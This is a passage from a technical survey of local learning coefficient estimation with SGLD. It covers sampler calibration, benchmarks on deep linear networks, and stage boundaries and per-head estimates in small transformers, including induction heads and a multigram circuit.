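If SGLD moves to weights with lower loss than the checkpoint, the average loss of the sampled weights can fall below the checkpoint's. The estimate is then negative, although no volume exponent can be. For example, if the checkpoint's loss is 2.00 and the average is 1.90, the estimate at $n\beta=30$ is $30 \times (1.90 - 2.00) = -3$.

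The size of the error depends heavily on the penalty. Suppose the loss near a checkpoint falls by 0.1 per unit of distance in one direction. SGLD drifts that way until the penalty stops it, which adds $-(n\beta\times0.1)^2/\gamma$ to the estimate. With $n\beta=30$, this is $-9$ if $\gamma=1$ and $-0.9$ if $\gamma=10$. Two research groups could therefore both calibrate sensibly and still get estimates with opposite signs at the start of a fine-tuning run.

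Lau and colleagues mention smaller steps, shorter chains and a stronger penalty as remedies, but all three also stop the sampler from exploring the geometry it is supposed to measure. As a compromise, they suggest keeping $\gamma$ between 1 and 10 and taking smaller steps over a longer chain. Carroll and colleagues point out that the estimator is defined for any weights and gives stable values when carefully calibrated.

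*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) avoided the problem in one experiment by replacing the training labels with the network's own outputs at each checkpoint. Each checkpoint then fits its data perfectly, so it is a global minimum by construction. In networks that learn in steps, the estimate rose at each step as the training loss fell. The loss curve already showed these steps, so the experiment tested the estimator but added no new information. With the replaced labels, the coefficient describes how tightly the network's current behaviour constrains its weights, regardless of how well that behaviour fits the original labels.

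### Networks with known coefficients

Checking LLC estimates against exact answers requires a network whose LLC is known. Deep linear networks are the most realistic option so far. They multiply their input by several matrices in turn, so they can compute only what a single matrix can. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, which makes their minima highly degenerate. The loss $(uv-s)^2$ is the smallest example. In 2024 Miki Aoyagi published a formula for the lowest LLC among the global minima of any such network. For ten 100 by 100 matrices whose product has full rank, the formula gives 5,000, while half the number of weights is 50,000.

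Lau and colleagues generated random deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and their estimates were close to Aoyagi's values. The estimates were also close when they first trained the networks with SGD and estimated the coefficient at the minimum it found. Each network size required its own tuning. Furman and Lau, who describe the same tests, reduced the step size from $5\times10^{-7}$ for networks of about a thousand weights to $2\times10^{-8}$ for the largest, and lengthened the chains from 10,000 steps to 50,000. Some chains still diverged.

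Furman and Lau also checked whether random batches distort the estimate by comparing SGLD with a classical sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On a small nonlinear network, the two agreed almost exactly for datasets of 100 to 100,000 samples.

Furman and Lau also tested whether rescaling the weights changes the estimate. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by a number and dividing the next layer's by the same number changes neither the output nor the exact LLC. The estimate also stayed the same when they rescaled over eight orders of magnitude, but only because they adjusted each layer's step size by hand to match. In a real fine-tuning run, nobody knows the right adjustment in advance, so a shift in scale between layers could still affect the LLC curve.

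Agreement on deep linear networks is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but weaker evidence about transformers. As Hitchcock and Hoogland note, the LLC of a deep linear network is always half the difference between the dimension of the weight space and the dimension of the set of minima. This excludes losses like $u^4$, where the LLC is lower. There is also no proof that SGLD samples these networks correctly. The known guarantees assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but it grows faster in deep linear networks with two or more layers.

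### A comparison of samplers

Aoyagi's formula gives the lowest LLC among all global minima, which may be lower than the LLC at the minimum being tested. Hitchcock and Hoogland therefore constructed minima whose LLCs are known exactly. They used the most degenerate minima in networks of up to 100 million weights. For more typical minima, they used networks of up to about 10,000 weights, because computing exact values in larger ones was too slow. They then compared SGLD with four alternatives. RMSPropSGLD sets each weight's step size from that weight's recent gradients, and AdamSGLD also averages gradients over time. SGHMC and SGNHT add momentum.

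On the most degenerate minima, every sampler could achieve an average error near zero at some step size, but a significant share of plain SGLD chains diverged at those step sizes. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less from run to run, although their advantage was less clear at 100,000 weights. Hitchcock and Hoogland prefer RMSPropSGLD because its failures are easier to notice. When the steps are too large, its estimates exceed the theoretical maximum by orders of magnitude, whereas AdamSGLD's estimates degrade gradually.

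The benchmark also measured how often two estimates came out in the right order. In the larger networks, RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD did better on this measure too, and they reached good ordering at smaller step sizes than they needed for accurate values. This is encouraging for anyone who only wants to know whether the LLC rose or fell. But the pairs came from randomly generated networks, which in the class of about 10 million weights ranged from 500 to 2,000 units wide and from 2 to 20 layers deep, so their coefficients can differ enormously. The benchmark doesn't test the harder task of ordering two neighbouring checkpoints from one fine-tuning run.

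The ranking also changed between typical minima and the most degenerate ones. In the small networks, where both were available, SGHMC and SGNHT did best overall. Plain SGLD was accurate at typical minima but underestimated the coefficient at the most degenerate ones. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD overestimated it at typical minima, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland couldn't explain.

### Comparing checkpoints from one run

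Estimates of the coefficient can reveal reorganization even if their absolute values are wrong. If every estimate is 20% too low, the curve still rises and falls at the right checkpoints. Researchers therefore keep the settings fixed throughout a run. For image networks, where the true values are unknown, Lau and colleagues likewise compare only models measured under the same conditions.

The error can still vary under fixed settings. In the benchmark, it depended on how degenerate the minimum was, which is what the curve is meant to track. If a network moves from a very degenerate minimum to a typical one, plain SGLD's estimate starts too low and ends about right, which exaggerates the rise. The direction would be correct, but the size of the rise couldn't be compared across runs. Convergence can also differ between checkpoints. Carroll and colleagues used the same settings everywhere, and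 at the end of some runs the loss traces still hadn't levelled off.

Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one test on the kind of curve a detector would use. They trained a four-layer transformer on ordinary text and estimated the LLC of a single attention head throughout training, at four step sizes between 0.0001 and 0.003. RMSPropSGLD produced similar curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, which could also return plausible but inaccurate values with no sign of error. Each curve took about 15 minutes on one Google TPU chip, while training the model took an hour. Producing one curve for each of the 32 heads would therefore take about eight hours.

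Re-estimating part of the curve at another step size is worth the extra computation. If a turning point moves to a different checkpoint when only the step size changes, it can't be used to tell when the network changed.

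## Does it mark induction heads and other stages of training?

The LLC changes while induction heads form, at least in a small language model trained from scratch. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated the LLC throughout training and placed a stage boundary wherever its curve paused or changed direction. This divided the run into five stages, and the team identified something the model was learning in four of them. But the LLC also fell at one point for reasons nobody has explained, and experiments on other small models have found both false alarms and missed changes.

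The language model has two layers with eight attention heads each, no MLPs and about 3.4 million weights. The team trained it for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens of text. Olsson and colleagues had already found induction heads in models of this design, so the team knew to look for them. The team also trained a transformer with about 52,000 weights on a synthetic regression task.

### How the curve sets the boundaries

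Hoogland and colleagues smooth the estimates by fitting a flexible curve, called a Gaussian process, and then calculate its slope against the logarithm of the training step. They place a boundary where the slope is zero, or where it comes closest to zero and is within a chosen tolerance of it. A boundary can therefore mark a peak, a trough, or a pause in a longer rise or fall.

The tolerance affects only the pauses. The boundaries also depend on the spacing of the checkpoints, the amount of smoothing and measuring time on a logarithmic scale. For example, an LLC that rises by 0.001 per step has a logarithmic slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000, so the same rate per step could count as a pause early in training but not later. Once researchers fix these choices, the procedure requires no further judgement.

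The rule is based on the idea of a Bayesian phase transition, in which the posterior settles around one solution and then moves to another. The LLC should then hold steady, change and hold steady again. Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy for training. A companion post, *Stagewise Development in Neural Networks*, points out that a language model's gradients never get close to zero during training, so the model doesn't pause at the minima that the theory describes. The post's working hypothesis is that the model is at a critical point (where the loss has zero slope) for some part of the data. Nobody has tested this, so the case for the boundaries depends on whether they match other measurements.

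### Five stages of a language model

| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | Which token tends to follow which |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | Common longer sequences, and the use of position |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | Attention to the previous token |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | Induction |
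| LM5 | 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | Nothing identified |

Bigram frequencies measure how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The model's predictions were closest to these frequencies around the boundary at step 900, where the difference was about 0.3 nats above the lowest possible value. After that, the model began to rely on more than the current token.

The model also started using position at this boundary. Replacing the positional embeddings (learned vectors that encode where each token is) with zeros had a negligible effect on the loss before step 900, but increased it afterwards. During LM2, the model became much better at completing common sequences of three or four tokens, even after allowing for its general improvement at the same positions in ordinary text.

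The induction circuit developed over a longer period. Two first-layer heads attended increasingly to the previous token during LM3 and LM4. During LM4, two second-layer heads began to attend from a repeated token to its earlier occurrence. In the same stage, the loss at the 500th token fell further below the loss at the 50th, as it had in Olsson and colleagues' models when induction heads formed.

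The circuit had started to form well before this. Near the start of LM2, the weights of the future induction heads began to line up with the outputs of first-layer heads, before the attention patterns or the model's predictions showed any sign of induction. The circuit therefore formed over most of three stages, and no single boundary marks its beginning and end.

The team found no significant development in LM5. They found one in LM3, but it doesn't explain why the LLC fell. They suggest the fall may be related to interaction between heads, and the companion post says it "remains mysterious".

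A development that falls within a stage is only weak evidence of a match, because the five stages cover the whole run and every development has to fall within one of them. LM4 alone lasts for 17% of training, so a gradual change could easily overlap with it by chance. The developments at step 900 are better evidence because they coincide with a boundary between stages.

There is also little evidence from interventions. In the language model, the team ablated only the positional embeddings. The attention measurements show where the heads attended, and the composition scores describe how the heads' weights fit together, but neither shows when the model's predictions came to depend on those heads.

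The team trained the model five times with different starting weights and data orders, and the curve divided into LM1 to LM4 every time. In three of the five runs, LM5 split into two stages. However, the matches between stages and mechanisms come from only one run.

### Five stages of a regression model

The second transformer learned to infer a rule from examples. Each prompt contains pairs $(x, y)$, where $x$ is a list of four random numbers and $y$ is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weights stay the same within a prompt but change between prompts. To predict $y$ for a new $x$, the transformer has to work out the weights from the earlier pairs.

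| Stage | Training steps | Change in loss | Change in LLC | What the model was learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | −0.32 | +21.4 | To predict zero whatever the examples |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | −2.21 | +149 | To infer the rule from the examples |
| LR3 | 40,000–126,000 | −0.07 | −12.3 | To specialise in inputs of typical size |
| LR4 | 126,000–320,000 | −0.05 | −44.1 | The same, with fewer active weights |
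| LR5 | 320,000–500,000 | −0.029 | +3.56 | Nothing identified |

Zero is the best prediction for a model that ignores the examples, because the weights in the sum average to zero across prompts. During LR2 the transformer learned to use the examples. In LR3 and LR4 it kept improving on ordinary prompts but got worse on prompts with unusually large inputs.

Shrinking weights in the normalisation layers are a plausible explanation for the fall in the LLC. Before the transformer produces its answer, a normalisation layer multiplies each of the 64 dimensions in the residual stream by a learned weight. During LR3 and LR4, many of these weights shrank to almost zero, so the transformer's answer depended on only a few dimensions. In LR4, weights in earlier normalisation layers shrank too. If one of these weights is exactly zero, some weights in the next layer can change without affecting the output,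 as in the earlier example with loss $u^2v^2$.

Each weight that goes from fully constrained to completely free lowers the LLC by 1/2, so only about 88 of the transformer's 52,000 weights would need to change this way to account for the whole fall of 44.1 in LR4. Hoogland and colleagues offer the shrinking weights as a partial explanation and say they haven't established that these caused the fall. The training had no weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, so something else must have pushed the weights towards zero.

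The rise in LR5 is too small to interpret. Estimates made with different random seeds had an average standard deviation of 4.2, which is larger than the rise.

### What does the LLC add to the loss?

For some stages, the LLC appears to add very little information beyond the loss curve. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the gap between the sampled weights' average loss and the checkpoint's loss. If training lowers the checkpoint's loss while the sampled weights' average loss stays the same, the gap widens by the amount the checkpoint's loss fell, so the LLC curve is the loss curve turned upside down and rescaled.

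The published figures suggest that the LLC estimate rose while induction heads formed because the trained weights' loss fell and the sampled weights' average loss barely changed. In LM4, the trained weights' loss fell by 0.40, and the language-model estimates used $n\beta=21.7$. If the sampled weights' average loss hadn't changed, the LLC would have risen by $21.7\times0.40=8.7$, close to the 8.62 it rose. The sampler's noise was probably strong enough to break the new circuit, so the circuit didn't lower the sampled weights' loss.

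The same calculation works for the first two stages of the regression model, where $n\beta$ was 66.7. It predicts LLC rises of 21.3 and 147, and the reported rises were 21.4 and 149. The comparison is approximate because the loss and the LLC come from different samples of data, and it does not test the shape of the curve within a stage. Still, it suggests that a rising LLC can look like independent confirmation of a change in the loss when it is largely the same measurement.

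When the LLC fell, by contrast, the average loss of the sampled weights improved more than the checkpoint's loss did. In LR4 the checkpoint's loss improved by only 0.05, but the fall in the LLC implies that the average loss of the sampled weights improved by about 0.71. The transformer had become much more tolerant of noise in its weights, and this was barely visible in its loss. Less than 5% of the total improvement in loss came during LR3 and LR4, while the LLC fell by a third of its earlier rise. In LM3 the difference was smaller, with the sampled weights improving by about 0.25 and the checkpoint by 0.18.

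Other measurements would have revealed some of these changes. The transformer's errors on large inputs show that something happened in LR3, and they take almost no compute to measure, but a researcher would have to think of testing large inputs first. Hoogland and colleagues see the LLC's main advantage as its ability to reveal a change without anyone knowing in advance what to measure. Researchers then have to find out what the change was.

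In the regression model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, which measure how sharply the loss curves, missed three of the four stage boundaries. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the LLC was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the LLC was falling. This is good evidence that the LLC estimates reflect more than curvature, at least for this transformer.

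The LLC's advantage is less clear for induction heads, because the bump in the loss and the comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens already reveal them with one evaluation per checkpoint. The LLC curve for the language model took around 200 hours on a single GPU, compared with about 6 hours to train the model. Using fewer chains later cut the estimation to about 2 hours per run on Google's TPU chips, still slightly longer than the 1.5 hours of training.

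### Why a rise or fall is ambiguous

*Stagewise Development in Neural Networks* proposes as a rough interpretation that a rise in the LLC means the model is forming new structure, such as an induction head, and a fall means it is compressing what it has into a simpler form. This fits most of the stages above, but not LM3, when the LLC fell while the model was still building its induction circuit.

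A fall in the local learning coefficient is easier to examine in a transformer that sorts numbers. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer model with two attention heads to sort lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. At each step, the model must copy the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it has just written. The model is so small that multiplying a few of its weight matrices shows which numbers each head attends to and which it copies.

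The LLC rose quickly as the model learned to sort, which took about 100 steps. It then stayed roughly level for a while, as the two heads copied overlapping ranges of numbers. Then each head specialized in its own ranges, and the LLC fell. This also happened without weight decay. The specialization counts as a reorganization because it changed which head handles which numbers. The loss on ordinary lists also fell at this stage, so the LLC wasn't the only sign of the change.

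An earlier forum post by the same researchers, *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers*, describes a change closer to relocation. In a version with three heads, the third head handled a small range of numbers when the LLC was at its peak. As the LLC fell, the second head took over that range, and the third head began to counteract the copying done by the other two. A fine-tuning detector would need to catch this kind of change. But the researchers inferred the change from the weights, and the post reports no ablations to confirm it.

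The same post gives a reason not to read the fall as a sign of specialisation. A model with only one head can't divide work between heads, yet its LLC also fell, at around the same step but by somewhat less. The head's copying pattern became more regular at that point, which might be a different kind of simplification. Across versions of the model, the size of the fall wasn't proportional to how much the heads specialised. The researchers say they have no conclusive evidence that specialisation caused the fall.

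When one algorithm replaces another, the LLC can rise or fall. Carroll and colleagues studied a case in which it should rise. Like the regression transformer above, theirs had to infer a rule from examples, but the rules came from a fixed set. A transformer can solve this task with ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any rule. It can also memorise the set and find the rule that best fits the examples, which is more accurate on the training prompts but fails on new rules.

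With 16 to 128 rules in the set, the transformers first approached ridge regression and then switched to memorising. Their error on new rules fell and then rose. Carroll and colleagues explain this with the free energy formula, which trades off how well a solution fits the data against how tightly it constrains the parameters. Training first finds a simple solution and later a more accurate, more tightly constrained one. In support, the finished memorising transformers had higher LLCs when there were more rules to memorise, and their LLCs rose above that of ridge regression at about the number of rules where transformers began to approach ridge regression temporarily.

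This supports the explanation but doesn't test the LLC as a detector. Carroll and colleagues estimated it only for finished transformers, so they didn't measure how it changed during the switch. They also identified the two solutions from the transformers' predictions, without looking for the components that produced those predictions. The explanation is also incomplete. It implies that every transformer should eventually start memorising, but those trained on 362 rules or more kept using ridge regression until the end of training.

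Grokking is a switch in the opposite direction, from memorising to a general method. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes it as a move between two basins, or low-loss regions, that fit the training data about equally well. In its main experiment, 100 small networks learned addition modulo 53 (addition that starts again from zero at 53). The average LLC rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new examples jumped, long after the networks had fitted the training examples.

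The LLC estimates showed a change that the training accuracy didn't, even though they used only training examples. But the trace of the Hessian peaked and fell along with the LLC, so it would have shown when the change happened about as well. The two diverged only after the networks had learned to generalise, when the trace began to rise while the LLC kept falling. The published curves are averages over 100 networks, so they don't show how closely the peak would predict the jump in a single run.

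The paper's theoretical results don't settle whether the LLC should rise or fall. The paper derives formulas for the LLC of a memorising network and of a typical generalising one. For networks with 1,024 hidden units, as in the experiment, the first gives at most 27,136 and the second gives 80,896, which would mean the LLC rises as the network goes from memorising to generalising. But the two numbers aren't directly comparable, because the memorising formula treats the first layer as frozen and leaves out its weights. The generalising formula also gives a lower value if the network uses fewer distinct units. The evidence for a fall therefore comes from the measurements.

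A fall in the LLC at constant loss is also hard to explain with the Bayesian theory, under which the posterior should not concentrate first on the solution with the higher LLC. Carroll and colleagues note that the smaller terms in the free energy formula could allow a switch from higher to lower LLC. Hoogland and colleagues leave a full explanation as an open problem.

A change in the LLC can show that the new weights are more or less tightly constrained than the old ones, but the direction of the change isn't enough to identify what kind of reorganization occurred. In fine-tuning, a new circuit might raise the LLC and a simplification might lower it. Moving a function to a different head could do either, depending on how efficiently the new head implements it.

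### False alarms

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a one-layer language model, a useful control because ordinary one-layer transformers can't form induction heads. Its LLC still fell between steps 400 and 900, and a bump in the loss followed. The same pattern appears in stage LM3 of the two-layer model. A fall in the LLC followed by a bump in the loss therefore isn't enough to conclude that a model is forming induction heads.

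The one-layer model also learned about bigrams, position and common sequences in the same way as the larger model, with the same turning point at step 900. But before that step its LLC was falling while the larger model's was rising, so the same developments can accompany opposite changes in the LLC.

A 2026 forum post argues more broadly against using the LLC to detect circuits. Its author trained the kind of toy network that Chen and colleagues used in their polygon experiments. The expected transition is a sudden jump in the effective rank of the weights, from about 1.81 to 2.00, as the network starts to make full use of both hidden units. Of 20 runs that differed only in random seed, only about a quarter had a clear plateau followed by a jump. In those runs, the LLC was higher at the jump than at randomly chosen points in the same run.

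The next experiment varied the sparsity of the inputs, meaning how often they are zero. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network represents exactly two inputs and the transition never happens, so a reliable detector should have changed little. But the LLC drifted about three times as much as at the standard sparsity of 0.7, where the transition can occur.

This is one person's unreviewed experiment on a very small network, and it doesn't directly contradict the results on transformers, where the stages were consistent across seeds. The result about drift also doesn't count much against the stage method, because the method uses turning points, and an LLC that climbs steadily can drift a long way without having any. The network at sparsity 0.3 also still has to learn its two inputs, so we would expect its LLC to change.

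The reply is only partly reassuring because the post doesn't report the number of turning points at each sparsity, so it can't show whether the stage method would have marked no boundaries. Testing this would require fixing the smoothing and tolerance in advance, then counting the boundaries in runs where no mechanism changes. Hoogland and colleagues' results don't include this count either. They found no significant development in the final stage of either transformer, but they acknowledge that their measurements could have missed one.

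The post also found that the network's features, its representations of individual inputs, appeared at around step 700, but the LLC didn't change measurably until the later jump in rank. A researcher who wanted to date the appearance of the features could therefore get the wrong date from the LLC, even if they looked only at turning points, because a real turning point can mark a different event.

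Reweighting could also cause false alarms, because the penalty in the language-model experiment was strong ($\gamma=100$). For a single weight with loss $u^2$, doubling the curvature would raise the estimate from 0.15 to 0.23 with those settings, but only from 0.45 to 0.48 with the settings for the regression model ($\gamma=13.3$).

### Missed changes

The sorting transformer continued to change after its LLC had levelled off. Late in training, the attention patterns of its two heads sharpened into distinct triangular regions. A measure of the patterns' regularity detected this change, but the LLC didn't. It isn't clear whether this was a reorganization or a tidier version of the same mechanism, because nobody knows what role the sharper patterns play.

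The LLC may also have missed a change when researchers trained the sorting model on lists with some neighbouring numbers swapped. After about 2,400 steps, one head began suppressing the numbers that the other copied. The rank of the heads' matrices fell sharply at this point, with no corresponding change in the LLC. But the rank measure treats what a head attends to and what it copies as independent, which they aren't, so the researchers point out that the disagreement might reflect a weakness in that measure.

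Two changes can also overlap so much that the LLC shows only one. In an unreviewed course project, a one-layer transformer was trained on both addition and multiplication modulo 113. It began to generalise on the two operations at different points in training, depending on how many examples of each it was trained on. The author expected the LLC to show a separate stage for each operation, but it declined only once. Large spikes in the loss made the curves noisy, so a cleaner experiment might have separated the two stages.

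Fine-tuning could easily produce overlapping changes, for instance if a model learns a new format and a new skill from the same examples. Hoogland and colleagues expect plateaus in the whole network's LLC to separate only large changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning. Detecting smaller or simultaneous changes requires separate LLC estimates for each attention head and each kind of data.

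## Can it show which attention head changed?

Researchers can estimate an LLC for a single attention head. In one small language model, they used curves of these per-head estimates to find a reorganization, then confirmed it with interventions. But a head's LLC can also change when the head has stayed the same, so researchers relying on these curves can identify the wrong head.

### Measuring one component or one kind of data

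*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) refines the LLC in two ways. The weight-refined LLC describes one component. To estimate it, the sampler moves only that component's weights and freezes all the others at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC describes the whole network on a chosen kind of data, such as code. The sampler moves every weight, but its gradients and the average loss are both computed on that data.

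Researchers can also combine the two. If $v$ stands for the component's weights, $u$ for all the others and $L'$ for the loss on the chosen data, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_v[L'(u^*,v)] - L'(u^*,v^*)\right),$$

where the average is over sampled values of $v$ only.

The weight-refined LLC can show that the data constrain a particular head more tightly than before, but not what the head does. The data-refined LLC can link a change to code or to prose without identifying the head. Combining the two can link a change in a particular head to a kind of text. If one head's LLC rises on text with repeated names and stays flat on other text, for example, the head has probably taken on some role in copying names. Only ablation can show whether the model's predictions depend on that role.

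Per-head estimates can also detect a change that the whole network's LLC misses, as when the two heads in the earlier example exchange all their weights.

Changing the data worsens the problem of checkpoints that are not at a minimum of the loss, because weights trained on general text are seldom at a minimum of the loss on code. Wang and colleagues trust the ranking of two heads' estimates more than the values themselves.

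### Why the heads' values don't add up

Suppose head A has a single weight $u$, head B has a single weight $v$, and both weights are zero. The table gives the LLC of the whole network and of each head with the other frozen.

| Loss | Network | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u^2+v^2$ | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $(u+v)^2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $u^2v^2$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

With the loss $u^2+v^2$, each head affects the loss separately, and the heads' LLCs add up to the network's. With $(u+v)^2$, either head can compensate for a change in the other. Freezing one head prevents this compensation, so the separate LLCs add up to more than the network's. With $u^2v^2$, the loss depends on the product of the two weights, as it might in a circuit that needs both heads. When both weights are zero, changing only one doesn't affect the loss, so each head has an LLC of zero.

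The loss $u^2v^2$ also shows how per-head values can mislead. If training moves $v$ from 0 to 1 and leaves $u$ at 0, the loss as a function of $u$ changes from 0 to $u^2$. Head A's LLC rises from 0 to 1/2 and head B's stays at 0, even though only head B has changed.

Something similar could happen in fine-tuning if an induction head stopped using the output of a previous-token head. The previous-token head's weights could then vary more without raising the loss, so its LLC would fall, even if it attended to the previous token exactly as before. Researchers would have to compare the heads' behaviour or use path patching to find out which head changed.

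Reweighting can raise a head's estimated LLC without changing its exact LLC, as it can for the whole network. Wang and colleagues used an even stronger penalty ($\gamma=200$) than Hoogland and colleagues used for the language model ($\gamma=100$).

### How the heads' curves separate

Wang and colleagues studied the same training run of the two-layer language model as in the previous section. They label its 16 heads by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 1:6 is the seventh head in the second layer.

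Hoogland and colleagues had already identified two previous-token heads (0:1 and 0:4) and two induction heads (1:6 and 1:7) from their attention patterns. Wang and colleagues classified the other 12 heads without using the LLC. Head 0:5 attends almost entirely to the current token. The remaining 11 are multigram heads, which help predict common token sequences, usually three or four tokens long and sometimes with gaps. To find which sequences a head helps predict, the team ablated it and examined the 1,000 predictions that worsened most. Three multigram heads specialise in closing pairs, such as brackets, quotation marks, or "neither" and "nor".

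The heads' weight-refined LLC curves start out similar and diverge during training, and heads of the same type develop curves of similar shape. In the second layer, multigram heads that had memorised more sequences ended training with higher LLCs, while heads with simpler tasks, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with lower ones. A standard clustering algorithm, given only the curves, sorted the heads into groups that matched their types.

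The match is less independent than it looks, because the team chose the number of groups by inspecting the curves. With two groups in the first layer, the algorithm put the multigram head 0:0 in the same group as the previous-token and current-token heads. The groups carried over to three more training runs, but with some errors in the first layer, such as misclassifying a previous-token head as a current-token head in one run.

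The multigram heads' LLCs began to fall after stage LM2 in all four runs. In some of these runs the whole network's LLC never fell, so there was no stage LM3, and only the per-head curves showed the change. Hoogland and colleagues found LM3 in all five of their runs. Sampling settings may explain part of the difference. On several kinds of text, Wang and colleagues found that the fall moved from steps 6,500–8,500 to about steps 5,500–8,000, which they attribute mainly to a slightly higher $n\beta$. Because the start of the fall can move by about 1,000 steps when the settings change, it dates the change in the heads only roughly.

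### Two induction heads that form at different times

On general text, the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, had almost the same LLC at the end of training. On code from GitHub, 1:6 had a much higher LLC than 1:7, and the multigram heads had lower LLCs than on general text. Wang and colleagues inferred that 1:6 specialises in repeated patterns common in code. They then ablated each induction head and compared the predictions that worsened most. The examples for 1:6 contained more punctuation and special characters, as expected, although this check relied on reading selected examples.

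On code, the LLC of induction head 1:7 peaked several thousand steps before that of 1:6, which also suggested that the heads formed at different times. To test this, the team ablated each induction head in turn and measured the advantage of long context, which then depends mostly on the other head. In both cases, the advantage developed at about the time that the remaining head's LLC peaked.

This is good evidence that a per-head LLC can show which head changed and roughly when. But it comes from one pair of heads in one run, and two of the four runs produced only one induction head. The team also already knew which heads to ablate, and with that knowledge, the ablations alone would have been enough to show when those heads changed.

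### The multigram circuit

The LLC curves were more useful for finding a circuit that nobody had described before. A one-layer transformer can predict only fairly simple multigrams. Around LM3, the two-layer model's behaviour starts to differ from a one-layer model's, so Wang and colleagues suspected that heads in different layers were beginning to work together to predict more complex multigrams.

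To look for this, they trained a one-layer model and used its predictions in place of real text. The loss then measured how far the two-layer model's predictions were from the one-layer model's. A head's LLC on this loss indicates how much the head contributes to simple multigrams.

Early in training, each head's LLC on this loss was similar to its LLC on ordinary text, but from around LM3 it fell relative to the latter. It fell furthest in a group of heads that included the previous-token, current-token and induction heads, which made sense because they had taken on other roles. But it also fell a lot in the first-layer multigram heads, even though ablation suggested that they mainly predicted multigrams throughout training.

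Wang and colleagues proposed that these first-layer heads had stopped predicting some simple sequences and started passing information to the second-layer multigram heads. Together, the heads would form a multigram circuit that can handle harder cases, such as nested brackets. They tested this without the LLC.

Ablation showed that head 0:7 had changed roles. At step 8,500, removing it made the model worse at predicting words it splits into several tokens, such as "Fitzgerald" and "transient". By the end of training, those words were no longer among the most affected predictions, and removing the head made the model worse at predicting closing brackets instead. Removing head 1:5 had a similar effect.

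The team used path patching to test the connection between the layers. On made-up sentences with brackets, they disrupted only what the first-layer multigram heads passed to head 1:5. This raised the loss on nested brackets from about when the proposed change of role should have occurred. By the end of training, it had little effect on the loss for brackets that weren't nested.

The weights also supported this, since the second-layer multigram heads became worse at reading the outputs of the first-layer ones during LM2 and then better at it during LM4.

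The change counts as a reorganization because existing heads took on new roles. It is also the strongest case so far of researchers using LLC curves to find one. They had an approximate time in mind before measuring anything, but the curves led them to the first-layer multigram heads. The path patching covered only one second-layer head in one training run, so it is stronger evidence for the connection to head 1:5 than for a circuit that includes all 11 multigram heads.

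The same ablations also showed that some functions moved from one head to another. At step 8,500, head 0:0 helped to predict "ago" in phrases such as "years ago". By the end of training, head 1:0 did this instead, though it had shown no earlier involvement. The completion of comparisons such as "more ... than" similarly moved from 0:7 to 1:1. Fine-tuning could cause moves like these, but the team found them by comparing ablations at two checkpoints and didn't link them to turning points in the heads' LLCs, so the results don't show whether the LLC would have detected them.

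### Comparison with ablation and curvature

Wang and colleagues also ablated each head throughout training and plotted how much the loss rose, which took less compute than estimating LLCs. The previous-token heads and the induction head 1:7 could be clearly identified from these curves. At the end of training, replacing each head's output with its output on a randomly chosen input ranked the heads in almost the same order as the LLC did.

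The two methods differed on a few heads. The LLC was better at separating the other induction head, 1:6, and the current-token head from the rest. Ablation was better at showing that 0:0 behaved unlike the other multigram heads for much of training. At step 8,500, this head spread its attention over the spaces between words, which it later stopped doing.

The trace of the Hessian, calculated for each head's weights, also separated some of the types. But its curves were noisier, and in the second layer they didn't clearly separate head 1:6 from the multigram heads. On code, the results were too noisy to interpret.

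A researcher who wants to monitor a few known heads would get most of the same information from ablation, with less compute. The LLC's main advantage in these experiments came from changing the data, which showed what a head had stopped doing as well as how much it mattered overall.

### Susceptibilities

To use the data-refined LLC, researchers have to choose a kind of data and rerun the sampler for each choice. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced susceptibilities, which reuse one set of sampled weights for a head to measure how it responds to many kinds of data, down to a single token in its context.

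The calculation uses two quantities for each draw. The observable $\phi$ is the increase in the loss on general text when only the head's weights change. The loss difference $\Delta L$ is the loss on the chosen token minus the average loss on general text. The susceptibility is minus their covariance:

$$\chi = -\left(\mathbb{E}[\phi\,\Delta L] - \mathbb{E}[\phi]\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta L]\right).$$

Suppose that the sampler draws three settings of a head's weights, and that we want the head's susceptibility to two tokens, X and Y.

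| Draw | $\phi$ | $\Delta L$ for X | $\Delta L$ for Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

For X, the products of $\phi$ and $\Delta L$ are 0, 0.06 and 0.18, which average 0.08, so the susceptibility is $-(0.08-0.2\times0.3)=-0.02$. For Y, the products are 0.06, 0.06 and 0, so the susceptibility is $-(0.04-0.06)=+0.02$.

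Changes that damage the head's general performance also worsen the prediction of X but improve the prediction of Y, which suggests that the head normally helps predict X and suppresses Y. All tokens share part of the covariance, so Baker and colleagues subtract the average over tokens before interpreting the sign.

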